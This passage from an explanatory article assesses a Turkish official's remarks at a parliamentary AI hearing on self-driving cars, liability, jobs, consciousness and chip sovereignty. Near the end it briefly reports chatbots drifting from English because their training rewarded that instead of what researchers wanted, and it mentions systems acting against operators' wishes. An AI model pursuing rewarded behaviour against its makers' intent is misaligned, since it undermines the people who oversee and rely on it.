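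Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since published analyses of tens of millions of miles in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Driverless cars still make mistakes in unusual scenes. In August 2023, a car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, drove into wet concrete at roadworks in San Francisco. Koç was right that unusual scenes are the weak point, but his videos could not show that a car can fail in ways no human driver would and still injure fewer people.

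### Who pays the fine?

One of Koç's videos showed police in the United States chasing a car for about fifteen minutes while the man in the driver's seat slept. Koç asked whether the ticket should go to the person who wrote the algorithm, the company that sold it or the driver, or whether they should share the blame. It was also unclear which country's law applied if the system came from abroad. He said that "neither we nor the OECD nor the United Nations" knew the answers, and that AI needed an international norm like the one for nuclear energy.

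He did not develop the comparison, but it has merit. The international conventions on nuclear liability make a plant's operator responsible for an accident, whoever was at fault, and require it to carry insurance. Victims then know whom to claim from. The comparison is limited because nuclear plants are few, large and licensed, while anyone can copy software across a border in seconds.

National law also covers some of his questions. Turkish traffic law already makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries whether or not the keeper was at fault, so a victim can seek compensation without waiting for a treaty. It is still unclear whether the keeper can recover that money from the manufacturer, and who, if anyone, committed an offence.

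Two years later, an MP interrupted Tancan's video of the Uber crash to ask who was penalized, and Tancan replied that this was one of the questions still to be answered. There had been more progress on international AI rules. The office represented Turkey in negotiations on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. Turkey had not signed it when Tancan spoke, but he expected it to sign soon.

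### Can AI replace people?

Müzeyyen Şevkin, an MP from Adana, had noticed Koç's remark near the start of his talk that first the horses disappeared and now the drivers were disappearing too. She asked how likely AI was to replace people, and what the government planned for young people, nearly a quarter of whom, she said, were already out of work.

Koç said that AI "absolutely cannot" take the place of people, because people will be the ones who produce it, but that the way they work will change. He said the word "miner" now made him think of data rather than coal.

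Koç's argument also assumes that something people make cannot take over the work people do. His own example contradicts this, because people made cars and cars still put carriage drivers out of business. He may have meant that producing AI will create enough new jobs, but the strategy aimed for 50,000 of them in a labour force of about 35 million.

Even the premise he stated is weaker than it was, because AI now does some of the work of producing AI, though people still set up that work. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, and reported that it had sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve is built on.

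The claim that jobs will change is more plausible. Earlier waves of automation ended many occupations without leaving most people unemployed. But coal miners seldom become data miners. Şevkin was also asking about people who had no job, and Koç's spoken reply included no plan for the young unemployed. İNGEV's *Kapsayıcı Büyüme için Dijital Dönüşüm*, a Turkish study of digital change and growth, argues that a small group of large companies is ready for advanced AI, while the small firms that employ most people often lack basic digital tools. It warns that inequality will rise seriously if this continues.

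### Consciousness

Şevkin had another question. Koç had said that AI could not interpret what it saw, so what would happen if it learned to?

Koç said that everybody asks whether AI will become conscious, and that things would change completely if it did. But he said AI was doing only jobs that were simple, repeatable or possible to model mathematically, and consciousness was "something that cannot be modelled mathematically". He therefore thought that conscious AI was not near.

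His conclusion is weaker than his argument implies. If AI can do only what mathematics can model, and mathematics can never model consciousness, then conscious AI is impossible, and there is no need to talk about "time". He gave no reason for the claim about consciousness, which is much disputed. Integrated information theory, for instance, proposes a mathematical measure of how conscious a system is, though many researchers reject it. A stronger argument for Koç's view would accept that consciousness can be modelled but deny that the model would be conscious, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

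The claim about what AI can do has held up less well. Neural networks are mathematical, but they can learn a task from examples without engineers modelling it first. For example, the office built its scanner system without anyone first writing an equation for a brain tumour.

The tasks are also no longer simple. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems are new every year and require written proofs, so solving them is not a repeatable job. AI agents also write and debug whole programs.

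None of this required finding out whether the models are conscious. Şevkin had asked about interpretation, which is an ability, so Koç's reply about consciousness did not answer her question.

### From data to chips

Koç had raised concerns about who controls digital technology before the hearing. In *The National Technology Initiative for Digitalization in the Public Sector*, a chapter from his time as head of the office, he called for an end to "domination over the collection and processing of digital data" by certain companies and countries. He rejected the idea that states could leave global competition to the market. He also wanted rules to make sure that AI and other new technologies benefit people, and tied the strategy to international principles of "trustworthy and responsible AI".

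At Turkcell he has talked more about what AI can do for networks. Telecom Review's *Turkcell's Digital Hub Journey in the Silk Road* summarises an interview on using AI and 5G to run the network more efficiently. In April 2025 he opened a meeting of a UN telecommunications group on AI in networks. BThaber's *Telekomünikasyonun paydaşları yapay zeka için buluştu* reports that he looked forward there to networks with "autonomous decision mechanisms".

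Koç's keynote in Barcelona in March 2026, reported in RCR Wireless' *AI infrastructure and data sovereignty will reshape telecom, says Turkcell*, was about countries' dependence on others for AI. He called AI the engine that processes data and said a country that does not control it will "remain a passenger moving along the road defined by others". He said graphics processors, fast memory and advanced chip factories had become strategic resources, and that their concentration in a few places made everyone else vulnerable. He described countries moving data and computing back onto their own territory, and presented Turkcell's partnership with Google Cloud as a way to do this.

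Koç's main point has stayed the same, but his view of what is scarce and what to do about it has changed. In 2023 he saw data as scarce and Turkish products as the remedy. By 2026 he saw chips and infrastructure as scarce, and his remedy included an American partner. The partnership does not address the shortage of chip suppliers that he had just warned about.

He has also become more willing to let machines make decisions. This is consistent with his earlier views, because routing phone traffic is very different from diagnosing a tumour. But his earlier question about liability also applies to an autonomous network that drops an emergency call, and the coverage of the keynote does not include his earlier call for an international norm.

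### Risks he left out

At the hearing, Koç warned that AI would make cyberattacks smarter, and that a hacker who took over a pacemaker could give the patient a heart attack. But in an hour and forty minutes he did not raise algorithmic discrimination, surveillance through face recognition, autonomous weapons or the use of AI to develop biological weapons. He also did not consider that a capable system might act against its operators' wishes without being conscious. These subjects are also missing from RCR Wireless' account of the 2026 keynote.

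Tancan covered some of them in 2025, including biased hiring, autonomous weapons and deepfakes in elections. He was speaking two years later, when such worries were much more familiar.

Loss of control came up once in 2023, when Mehmet Erdoğan, an MP from Gaziantep, recalled visiting a company in France where an engineer said that two AI models had invented their own language and that he had pulled the plug. Koç did not take up the point. The story closely resembles a much-repeated one about Facebook's negotiating chatbots in 2017. Those chatbots drifted away from English because the researchers had not rewarded them for sticking to it, a small but real example of a system doing what its training rewarded instead of what its makers wanted.
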